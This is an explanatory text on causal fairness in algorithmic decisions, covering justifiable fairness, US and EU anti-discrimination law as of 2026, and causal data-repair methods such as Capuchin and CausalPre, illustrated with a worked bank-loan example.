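Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, keep the distinction between admissible and inadmissible attributes but give up the attempt to compare individuals. Their criterion, justifiable fairness, allows the protected attribute to influence the decision only through admissible attributes. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, state it as a series of interventions. Let S be the protected attribute, O the decision and K a set of other attributes. The decision is justifiably fair if

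P(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

for every decision o, every combination of values k, and every set K that includes all the admissible attributes.

If income is the only admissible attribute, the bank fails the criterion, because with everyone's income set to high, it would approve 76% of the advantaged group and 56% of the disadvantaged group.

The requirement to try larger sets catches biases that offset each other. Suppose the bank replaced its 0.1 bonus for advantaged applicants with a 0.1 penalty. The penalty would cancel the benefit of their postcodes, so setting everyone's income to high would give both groups a 56% approval rate. Setting the postcode as well would reveal the penalty, because the approval rate for advantaged applicants would then be 10 percentage points lower.

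Salimi and colleagues use two imaginary colleges to show where other tests fail. In both, department choice is admissible. The first college selects students based on their hobbies, which differ between men and women.

| Applicants | College that selects on hobbies | College that selects on qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Men, department A | 80% | 100% |
| Women, department A | 20% | 80% |
| Men, department B | 20% | 44% |
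| Women, department B | 80% | 20% |
| All men | 32% | 50% |
| All women | 32% | 50% |

The first college satisfies demographic parity because most applicants of each sex choose the department less likely to admit them. If hobbies reveal sex perfectly, the college also passes the proxy test of Kilbertus and colleagues, because changing applicants' hobbies would also change their choice of department, leaving the overall admission rate at 32%. It fails justifiable fairness, which holds the department fixed, because the admission rates for men and women differ by 60 percentage points within each department.

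The second college admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, yet it appears to favour men in both departments. Half of each sex is qualified. Only a tenth of the men apply to department A, all of them qualified, while women divide equally between the departments. If the college assigned everyone to the same department, it would admit half of the men and half of the women, so it is justifiably fair. Comparing admission rates within departments gives the wrong answer, as in the Berkeley example with unrecorded preparation. An analyst can get the right answer from the intervention only by knowing that qualifications influence both the choice of department and the decision.

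Justifiable fairness compares groups, so it does not rule out opposite biases against different individuals. Salimi and colleagues accept this because they hold that nobody can estimate individual counterfactuals from data. Comparing groups lets them give a sufficient condition that does not require the complete causal graph. The user lists the admissible attributes, and among people with the same values for those attributes, the decision must be statistically independent of all other attributes. For the bank, this means applicants with the same income must have the same approval rate, whatever their race and postcode.

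## Who decides which pathways are legitimate?

Justifiable fairness, like every criterion that permits some paths, requires a list of admissible attributes, which the bank cannot derive from its records. Given the causal graph, the bank can calculate that the effect of race on its decisions through income accounts for 8 of the 28 points, but not whether those 8 points are acceptable.

Banks in two cities could hold identical files even if the income gaps between groups had different causes. In one city, employers might pay the disadvantaged group less for the same work. In the other, they might pay equally for equal work, with incomes differing because the groups tend to prefer different occupations. Any calculation would give the same result on both files, although many people would judge the path through income more harshly in the first city.

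Payroll records could show which city a bank is in, but they would not settle whether the bank may use income in its lending decisions. Suppose the records proved that discrimination by employers had caused the whole income gap. One person might conclude that the bank must stop relying on income. Another might reply that the employers owe compensation and the bank may keep lending based on ability to repay. They agree on the facts and the causal graph but disagree about what a lender owes to people whom someone else has wronged.

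### Income, postcode and education

The usual argument for letting a bank consider income is that income predicts repayment and the bank did not cause the difference in pay. An underpaid applicant still has to repay the loan from her actual wages, and a default could leave her worse off than a refusal. If the bank ignored income and covered the losses, it would be paying for the employers' wrong, probably by charging its other customers more.

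The case against is that the bank turns an unfair wage into a refused loan. People who cannot borrow find it harder to buy a home or train for a better job, so the inequality may grow, and it will show up in the next training set. On this view, a bank can have a duty not to pass on an injustice even if it had no part in creating it.

Predictive power alone cannot justify using an attribute, because it would sometimes justify using race. In the earlier example of prejudiced employers, race itself predicts default, but few people would let a lender use it for that reason. The argument that lenders did not cause the underlying discrimination is also stronger in some cases than in others. A bank has little influence over wages, but if lenders once refused mortgages in certain districts, they helped to create the segregation that now makes postcodes informative about race.

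The bank can test whether postcodes help predict repayment by comparing borrowers of the same race and income. If those in favoured postcodes repay no more often than the rest, the postcode is useful only as a stand-in for race or income. The test covers only people who received loans. Even if it shows that postcodes help predict repayment, it doesn't settle whether using them is morally acceptable.

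Education is harder to classify as a legitimate or illegitimate pathway because its relevance depends on the decision. A medical degree matters for surgery, while a school certificate may reveal little about someone's ability to do manual work. The feature at issue in the Earnest settlement was even less directly related to the applicant, because it measured how often other students from the same college had defaulted.

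An attribute can also be partly admissible. Suppose underpayment accounts for half of the income gap in the loan example. Without it, 50% of the disadvantaged group would have a high income instead of 40%, and the path through income would contribute 4 points instead of 8. A regulator could in principle allow those 4 points and forbid the 4 that come from underpayment. But the bank could not tell which of its low-income applicants would have earned more if employers had paid fairly.

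### How US law draws the line

US law mostly does not address how the groups came to differ. On the path Race → Education → Job, the legal question is why the employer relies on education, not why education differs by race.

The leading case is Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court found that both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees and that neither was significantly related to job performance. It held the education requirement unlawful even though Duke Power did not run the schools.

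An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defence is the closest US law comes to a test of admissibility, and its strictness is disputed. Federal guidelines from 1978 require employers to validate any selection procedure with an adverse impact, and list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. On that reading, almost any attribute with a plausible connection to the job is admissible.

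Even a justified practice is unlawful if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. If the same rule applied to the bank, a plaintiff could point out that dropping the postcode from the race-blind model cuts its gap from about 21 points to about 9. The bank would have trouble defending the postcode if the simpler model predicted default equally well. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the plaintiff prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost. A reasonable doubt about effectiveness or cost would defeat the claim, so the bank might be able to keep the postcode if dropping it raised defaults even slightly.

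The plaintiff must also show that the practice caused the disparity. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice responsible, not just show that most cannery workers were non-white and most other workers white. In Inclusive Communities (2015), the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required "robust causality", which protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

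The robust causality test concerns the effect of the practice on the gap, whereas path-specific effects in the fairness literature measure the effect of race on the decision. The two agree in the loan example. If the bank stopped rewarding favoured postcodes, the gap would fall by 10 points, from 28 to 18, and the path through the postcode also contributes 10 points.

When a rule combines attributes, part of the gap it produces may not belong to any single path. In the variant where the bank rewarded income and postcode only in combination, 5 points of the gap belonged to neither path alone. A plaintiff challenging the rule itself would not need to divide those 5 points between the paths, because abolishing the rule would remove all 18 points that come from income and postcode.

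The 8 points that pass through income require both unequal incomes and a bank that rewards high ones, so removing either would eliminate them. A causal model can establish this, but it can't determine which of the two should count as creating the 8 points, because that depends on the meaning of "create". The Office of Legal Counsel says that the practice itself, and not "external factors", must have caused the impact. A strict reading of that would excuse any employer who relies on a difference that arose elsewhere, and it is hard to see how Griggs could then remain good law.

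The same disagreement arises over another set of federal guidelines, on affirmative action, which advise employers to consider "circumstances which may be the result of discrimination by other persons or institutions". The Office of Legal Counsel regards that advice as unlawful, partly because it ignores robust causality.

### Where legal and causal categories diverge

Direct effects resemble disparate treatment, and indirect effects resemble disparate impact, but neither match is exact. Plečko and Bareinboim rely on the first resemblance when they interpret the direct effect of sex on pay as evidence of disparate treatment.

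Purpose matters in law but does not appear in a causal graph. Two lenders might apply the same postcode-based formula, one to exclude Black applicants and the other for an innocent reason. Only the first commits disparate treatment, but the path-specific effects are identical.

Deleting race from the data causes a different mismatch. The race-blind loan model has no direct arrow from race to the decision, but about 3 points of its gap still come from the loan officers' racial preference. The officers' disparate treatment would probably reach a court as a disparate-impact claim against the bank.

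Disparate impact also covers more than indirect effects. Suppose members of one racial group are younger on average, and an employer requires ten years' experience. Race does not cause age, so a causal analysis would classify the resulting hiring gap as spurious. A plaintiff could still argue that the requirement excludes more of that group without being necessary for the job. Conversely, a large indirect effect is lawful if it passes through an attribute that the employer can justify using and cannot replace.

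### Can a repair be disparate treatment?

Most data repairs use the race column to change how groups fare. The closest precedent is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

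The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, the bank could be at fault for dropping the postcode to narrow the gap. But refusing an equally effective, less discriminatory model makes an employer liable for disparate impact. The Office would resolve this dilemma by confining disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

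The federal government has made a similar argument about algorithms. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced in a press release that it was joining a lawsuit by the company xAI against Colorado's AI law, which required developers and deployers to guard against unintended disparate impact. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the government contended that the law in effect forced developers and deployers to "expressly use demographic characteristics" when building models. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports a further argument that where places are limited, as in hiring, making an algorithm more favourable to one group makes it less favourable to another.

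That argument is strongest against massaging, which changed 70 advantaged applicants from approved to refused, and against reweighing, which put disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with similar incomes. It is weaker against a repair that removes only the bank's 10-point direct preference. Advantaged applicants would lose from that repair too, but they would lose an advantage based on race. A developer could also argue that New Haven threw out results that particular firefighters had already earned, while a data repair happens before anyone applies. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not discuss training data, so it does not resolve whether these distinctions matter.

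### US law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, but the statutes and precedents remain. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review pending cases, including those under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, civil rights groups responded that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

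The change that would matter most to the bank is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal of the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the old wording to 1977 and objects that the bureau has abandoned 50 years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

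The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment on 9 June 2026. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. Private plaintiffs can still sue unless courts decide otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. An employer therefore has to weigh the risk of such a suit against the government's suspicion of race-conscious corrections. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

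Mobley v. Workday is a private suit of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through the software.

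On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims against Workday proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that one plaintiff may pursue the allegation that its tools infer disability from medical leave or from patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin also held that Workday could be directly liable under California law because it allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim because the plaintiffs had not sought permission to add it. In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

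These rulings decide only which claims may go forward, not whether the software discriminates. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That answers an allegation about a direct path, but the disability claim concerns an indirect one, Disability → Employment gap → Rejection. The outcome of that claim may depend on whether an employer can justify using employment gaps.

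State law is changing too. Colorado replaced its AI law on 14 May 2026, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new statute replaces the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with transparency and documentation requirements. The statute also gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

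### The EU's rules on biased data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and recruitment, to look for biases in their data and correct them. The duty covers biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. Existing equality law therefore determines which differences are discriminatory under the Act.

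*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed its high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

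The amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this. A new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, but does not require these additional groups to check for bias. Any organisation may use sensitive data in this way only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass them to others, and must record why it needed them.

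US officials treat the use of race in building a model as suspect, but EU law expressly permits it for correcting bias. However, the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, and this could obstruct repairs. A bank that repaired its file and then deleted the ethnicity column would have to collect the information again to check whether the repair still worked on new applicants. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed between the test and the pilot, which suggests that the bank would need to check.

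### Causal graphs as evidence

Neither the executive order nor the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion relies on a causal graph, and Article 4a does not require one. Published accounts of the June ruling in Mobley do not mention one either, which is unsurprising because the judge was ruling on the allegations before considering evidence. Another court or regulator may have used one, but these documents contain no example.

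Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that institutions publish a graph before using a model, with each path marked as allowed or forbidden. An auditor would then estimate the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only. Publishing the graph in advance would stop a lender from claiming, only after a complaint, that the model was really using education or postcode.

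Two experts independently drew a causal graph for the study and marked which arrows were admissible. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers settled the differences by consulting supervisory guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work. Two experts are too few to show how far lenders, regulators and rejected applicants would agree.

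The proposal also lets the institution under scrutiny write the first draft of the causal graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the proposal on 10,000 artificial credit applicants. In one version, sex affected approval only through debt and credit score, which were marked as admissible in the graph. The model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, but the measured harm was zero. In another version, the data contained direct discrimination against women. With the correct graph, the measured harm was 43%, far above the 5% the researchers would tolerate. When they left out the direct arrow from sex to approval, it fell to 1.2%, so the discriminatory model passed.

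## How is a training set repaired with a causal graph?

Once the bank has a causal graph and has decided which paths to forbid, it can try to rewrite its loan file so that a model trained on it does not learn from those paths. Zhang and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2017, in the paper that introduced the loan example's graph. Their repair changes how decisions depend on applicants' characteristics but does not change the pattern of races, incomes and postcodes in the file.

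### The 2017 algorithm

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Learn the causal graph from the data. A standard procedure, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every pair of variables. It then deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent, given some of the others. The user can add an order in time, so that no arrow runs from occupation to age, for example.
2. Compute the protected attribute's direct effect on the decision, and its indirect effect along every path through an attribute that the user considers illegitimate, such as the postcode.
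3. If either effect exceeds a threshold τ, such as five percentage points, calculate a new probability table for the decision. This table gives the chance of approval for each combination of the decision's direct causes.
4. Generate a new dataset from the model, using the new table for the decision and the original tables for everything else.

Many new tables would meet the threshold, so the third step looks for the one that disturbs the data least. It minimises

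Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²

where v runs over every possible combination of values in a record, P(v) is that combination's share of the original data, and P′(v) is its share after the repair. Both effects must be at most τ, and every entry in the table must be a valid probability. Problems of this type, with squares to minimise and linear constraints, are called quadratic programs, and computers solve them quickly.

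The output consists of generated records, so the repair does not say which real applicants the bank treated unfairly.

### Repairing the loan file

The simplest causal repair of the loan file removes the forbidden influences completely. The bank keeps the 0.4 it adds for a high income and replaces the other two bonuses with their averages across all applicants. Since 55% of applicants live in favoured postcodes and half belong to the advantaged group, the averages are 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Adding them to the original 0.1 gives

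approval probability = 0.26 + 0.4 (if income is high)

With this formula, the approval rate is 50% for the advantaged group and 42% for the disadvantaged group. The overall rate stays at 46%, and the remaining 8-point gap is due entirely to income. Massaging and reweighing removed that gap as well.

The quadratic program would not produce this formula, because much smaller changes satisfy its constraints. With a threshold of 5 points, it gives the following solution for the loan file.

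| Income and postcode | Advantaged, before | Advantaged, after | Disadvantaged, before | Disadvantaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, favoured postcode | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| High income, other postcode | 60% | 57% | 50% | 53% |
| Low income, favoured postcode | 40% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Low income, other postcode | 20% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| All | 60% | 59% | 32% | 31% |

The direct effect and the effect through the postcode have each fallen from 10 points to 5, so the file passes. But the overall gap has fallen only from 28 points to 27, and the disadvantaged group receives slightly fewer loans than before.

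This happens because the program minimises squared changes in shares of the file, so changing the decisions of a small group adds little to the total. The program also measures the direct effect across the incomes and postcodes of disadvantaged applicants, most of whom live outside the favoured postcodes. Few advantaged applicants live outside those postcodes, so lowering the approval rates of those few reduces the measured effect while adding little to the total. To reduce the postcode effect, the program mostly lowers the approval rates of disadvantaged applicants who live in favoured postcodes.

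Across the incomes and postcodes of advantaged applicants, the direct preference for them has grown from 10 points to 15. The program also checks effects in the opposite direction, but that check only catches a preference for the disadvantaged group. A bank could avoid the problem by requiring equal approval rates for everyone with the same income, as the simple formula does.

### Results on census data

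Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on Adult, the US income dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and a high income as the favourable "decision". They treated marital status as an illegitimate basis for that decision. They reduced every attribute to two categories to keep learning the graph manageable.

The repair reduced the direct effect of sex from 0.025 (2.5 percentage points) to 0.013, and the indirect effect through marital status from 0.175 to 0.049, leaving both below the threshold of 0.05. The researchers then trained models on the repaired data and measured the same effects in predictions for people whose records they had not repaired. The table gives the results for a support vector machine. Results for a decision tree were almost identical.

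| Repair | Direct effect in training data | Indirect effect in training data | Direct effect in predictions | Indirect effect in predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal repair | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 80.5% |
| Distribution alignment | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −0.142 | 0.288 | −0.124 | 0.271 | 76.8% |

Distribution alignment, Feldman and colleagues' method, removed the indirect effect from the training data, but nearly all of it returned in predictions for people whose features had not been aligned. Alignment also distorted the training data more than four times as much as the causal repair did, by a chi-squared measure. Local massaging, which changes labels separately within groups of comparable people, replaced a small direct effect with a larger one in favour of women and worsened the indirect effect.

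The second test used 60,421 records from the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the decision. The direct effect of sex was 0.220, and the indirect effect through marital status was only 0.001. The repair lowered the direct effect to 0.050 and left the indirect effect unchanged.

The 2017 paper concluded that only its approach could ensure that models trained on repaired data would not discriminate, but it had tested such models only on the Adult data. In a longer version, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu also trained four kinds of model on the repaired Dutch data. The direct effect in the models' predictions was 0.059 for logistic regression and between 0.098 and 0.103 for the other three, all above the threshold. They therefore left fair prediction to future work.

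The repair reduced accuracy modestly. On Adult, accuracy fell from about 81.8% for models trained on the original data to between 80.5% and 81.3%. On the Dutch data, it fell by between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Stricter thresholds require larger changes to the data. Lowering the threshold on Adult from 0.10 to 0.025 increased the distortion by about half.

The finding of discrimination in Adult depends on treating marital status as illegitimate. If it were admissible, only the direct effect of 0.025 would count, and the algorithm would return the data unchanged. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Interventional Fairness* that Adult records household income for married people and contains more married men than married women. Part of the 0.175 effect through marital status may therefore come from adding a spouse's earnings, which is not evidence that an employer underpaid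 anyone.

For some attributes, the algorithm cannot compute the indirect effect because a mediator lies on both a forbidden and a permitted path. With education as the illegitimate attribute in Adult, the data and graph only narrow the effect to between −0.114 and 0.361. In such cases, the 2017 version deletes every arrow that could carry the forbidden influence into the decision. The longer version keeps the arrows and requires the upper limit of the range to fall below the threshold, which distorted the data about a quarter less than deleting them did.

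### Capuchin

Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built to enforce justifiable fairness, needs only a list of admissible attributes. It changes the records until they meet the conditional independence that is sufficient for justifiable fairness. For the bank, with income admissible, this means

P(approved | race, postcode, income) = P(approved | income)

Its quickest method, independent coupling, keeps the overall approval rate at each income level and applies it equally to every race and postcode. Among 1,000 applicants, 500 have a high income. The bank approved 228 of the 300 advantaged applicants in this group and 112 of the 200 disadvantaged ones, 340 in total, or 68%. The repair applies that rate to both groups, giving 204 and 136 approvals. At low incomes, the bank approved 72 of 200 advantaged applicants and 48 of 300 disadvantaged ones, or 24% overall, so the repaired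 numbers are 48 and 72.

The overall approval rates become 50.4% and 41.6%. The gap is 8.8 points instead of the 8 that the simple formula left, because a high income now adds 44 percentage points to an applicant's chances instead of 40. High earners more often belong to the advantaged group and live in favoured postcodes, so their average approval rate includes some of the bank's old preferences. The repair counts that part as an effect of income. A causal graph would show that income does not cause these 4 extra points, but conditional independence does not distinguish them from the other 40.

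Capuchin's other methods search for smaller changes to the file. One counts the decisions for each combination of race and postcode at each income level, and looks for the closest table of counts in which every row has the same proportions of approvals and refusals. Another turns independence into a rule about which records must exist. If the file contains an approved advantaged applicant and a refused disadvantaged one, both with high incomes, it must also contain a refused advantaged applicant and an approved disadvantaged one with high incomes. Capuchin numbers duplicate records so that the rules also account for frequencies, then uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many logical conditions as possible, to search for the fewest records to add or delete.

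Salimi and colleagues tested these methods on the Adult dataset, treating marital status as inadmissible and attributes such as occupation, education and working hours as admissible. Their most flexible version, which gave the solver only a small fraction of the rules, removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%. On the smaller Compas dataset, which involved few attributes, the simpler methods did better than the solver.

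All the repairs of Adult affected fairness about as much as deleting sex and marital status did, but they gave more accurate models. Salimi and colleagues explain that the repairs enforced independence only approximately. This weakens the case for the method, because after an exact repair race and postcode would add nothing to a prediction from income, and an ideal model would ignore them just as if the bank had deleted both columns. Most of any advantage over deletion must therefore come from influence that the repair failed to remove. Repair can still prepare a complete dataset for release to people who need every column, which deletion cannot do.

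### OTClean and CausalPre

OTClean enforces similar conditions using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) tested it alongside Capuchin and their own system. OTClean performed reasonably on Compas, which has about 6,000 records, but ran out of memory on Adult, even with 256 gigabytes. The original version also alters the records of the people whose outcomes the model will predict, so Zheng and colleagues added a version that alters only the training data.

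They also object that enforcing only independence can produce absurd records. In their example, an employer hires men for manual work more often than equally strong women. A repair could make hiring depend only on strength by changing the data so that every man is strong and every woman is weak. This would satisfy the independence condition, but the data would no longer describe the applicants accurately.

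CausalPre avoids this by estimating how all the attributes other than the label vary together, and preserving that pattern. It then generates new labels from the admissible attributes and from others unrelated to the protected attribute. On the loan file, this would produce the same approval rates as independent coupling, 68% and 24%. The pattern is hard to preserve in a large dataset, because 20 attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations. CausalPre therefore divides the attributes into small overlapping groups of the most closely related ones, and generates the records one group at a time.

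Census-KDD, the largest of the three real datasets in the test, has 196,130 records and 28 attributes. CausalPre processed it in under two minutes. It cut measured discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks. The researchers suggest that the reduction was smaller for the more powerful models because they pick up more of the complicated correlations left in the data, including spurious ones. Utility, measured by AUC, fell by less than 0.7%.

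The researchers counted a repair as invalid if it left more discrimination than the original data or gave less useful predictions than deleting the protected and inadmissible attributes. Capuchin's methods often produced invalid repairs, while CausalPre's repairs were valid on every dataset. They also tried mixing the repaired distribution with the original to recover some accuracy. On the Adult and Census-KDD datasets, discrimination could remain even when the repaired distribution made up 99% of the mixture.

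### Ambiguous and missing attributes

These systems rely on the user being able to label each attribute as admissible or inadmissible. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give an example in which neither label fits. A loan applicant's postcode may reveal their race, but it may also show that they live in a town whose only large factory is about to close. Blocking the postcode would discard legitimate evidence about whether they will repay.

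Their system, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to the causal graph to represent such legitimate information. The hidden attribute influences both the label and some of the inadmissible attributes, but is independent of the protected attribute. Since nobody has recorded it, LatentPre alternates between guessing its value for each person and updating the model to fit those guesses. This works only if enough recorded variables depend on the hidden attribute, so the system divides the affected inadmissible attributes into two groups and removes the direct links between the groups.

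To simulate ambiguity, the researchers randomly marked useful attributes as inadmissible, one each in Adult and Compas and six in Census-KDD. In another test, they removed such attributes.

| Dataset | Fall in discrimination, ambiguous attributes | Loss of utility | Fall in discrimination, missing attributes | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Compas | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
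| Census-KDD | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

Removing the forbidden arrows makes the data fairer. The hidden attribute is included to recover accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues state that it does not itself make the data fairer.

However, this method recovers accuracy by making predictions depend again on the postcode, which race influences and the user has declared inadmissible. The repaired file does not include the hidden attribute, so a model trained on it can infer the factory only from the postcode. The researchers found almost no association between the hidden attribute and race or sex, which makes the attribute's influence on the label easier to defend. But justifiable fairness applies to the model's decisions, and its strict definition still forbids the path Race → Postcode → Decision.

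### Adapting features and generating new data

Other methods use a causal graph to change people's features as well as their labels. Plečko and Meinshausen's fair data adaptation (2020) works through the graph from causes to effects. At each step, it replaces the value for a person from the disadvantaged group with the value at the same quantile in the other group. For example, if a woman's savings exceed those of 30% of comparable women, her savings would be changed to the amount that exceeds those of 30% of comparable men. Unlike Feldman and colleagues' alignment, this comparison takes account of the person's already adapted characteristics. The user can also leave admissible attributes unchanged.

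If the bank kept incomes as they are, the method would give disadvantaged applicants the other group's postcodes and direct treatment. Their approval rate would rise from 32% to 52%, while the advantaged group's would stay at 60%. The gap would again be 8 points, and overall approval would rise to 56%. Giving the advantaged group the disadvantaged group's postcodes and direct treatment instead would lower its rate to 40%, leave the other group's at 32%, and bring overall approval to 36%. The choice of reference group therefore affects how many loans the repaired data appear to justify.

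DECAF, by van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), generates an entirely synthetic dataset. It trains a separate neural network to produce each variable from its direct causes in a given graph. After training, the user cuts the forbidden arrows by giving each affected network substitute values that do not depend on the person's own. If those values were random draws from the loan file, the synthetic approvals would follow the simple formula, 0.26 plus 0.4 for a high income. Because the cuts come after training, one trained system can produce datasets for several definitions of fairness.

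FairPFN, by Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), does not require a causal graph of the user's dataset. Its developers generated many artificial datasets from random causal models, each with a biased outcome and a version of that outcome without the protected attribute's influence. They trained a neural network to predict the unbiased version from the biased one. Given a real dataset, the network predicts fair outcomes directly, so it replaces both the repair and the model that would be trained on the repaired data. The user has to trust that the real data resemble the artificial datasets.

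### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees behind Capuchin, CausalPre and LatentPre apply only to a "reasonable" classifier, meaning one whose chance of a favourable decision for each person is close to the chance in the training data. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no repair can protect against a model that ignores its data. But lenders usually turn a predicted chance into a yes or no. After the simple repair, as after massaging, a 50% cut-off would select exactly the high-income applicants, so the 8-point gap in the data would become a 20-point gap in decisions, still due only to income. If a repair allows small differences due to race, a cut-off can enlarge those too. For example, people with predicted chances of 52% and 48% would receive opposite decisions.

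Most of the reported reductions in discrimination refer to a measure that Salimi and colleagues call the ratio of observational discrimination. It compares the two groups' odds of a favourable decision among people with the same admissible attributes a:

ROD = [P(O = 1 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 0 | S = 1, a)] / [P(O = 0 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 1 | S = 1, a)]

Here O is the decision, S = 0 is the privileged group and S = 1 is the protected one. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Among the bank's high-income applicants, the original ratio is (0.76 × 0.44) / (0.24 × 0.56), or about 2.5. The experiments average such ratios and convert them to a scale on which 0 means no discrimination. Zheng and colleagues use the absolute value of the logarithm, so a 77% fall on their scale does not mean that 77% fewer people suffer discrimination.

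The ratio is also a statistical measure, so it has the weakness that causal models were supposed to overcome. Salimi and colleagues describe an imaginary college that selects on qualifications and is justifiably fair, yet men's odds of admission to department B are 3.2 times women's. If qualifications were unrecorded, Capuchin would repair the college's data by giving both sexes the same admission rate within each department, 83% in A and 36% in B. The college admitted half of each sex, but in the repaired data it admits 60% of women and 40% of men. Capuchin's condition is sufficient for justifiable fairness but not necessary, so Capuchin can alter decisions that were already fair.

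Testing on unrepaired records is realistic, because future applicants' records will not be repaired either. Salimi and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds on new data if the protected and inadmissible attributes have the same distribution, for given admissible attributes, as in the repaired file. Independent coupling preserves this distribution exactly if the population does not change, while the MaxSAT and table-fitting methods preserve it only approximately. But the test labels are also unrepaired, so a very small loss of accuracy or AUC may mean that the repair was precise, or that it changed few predictions.

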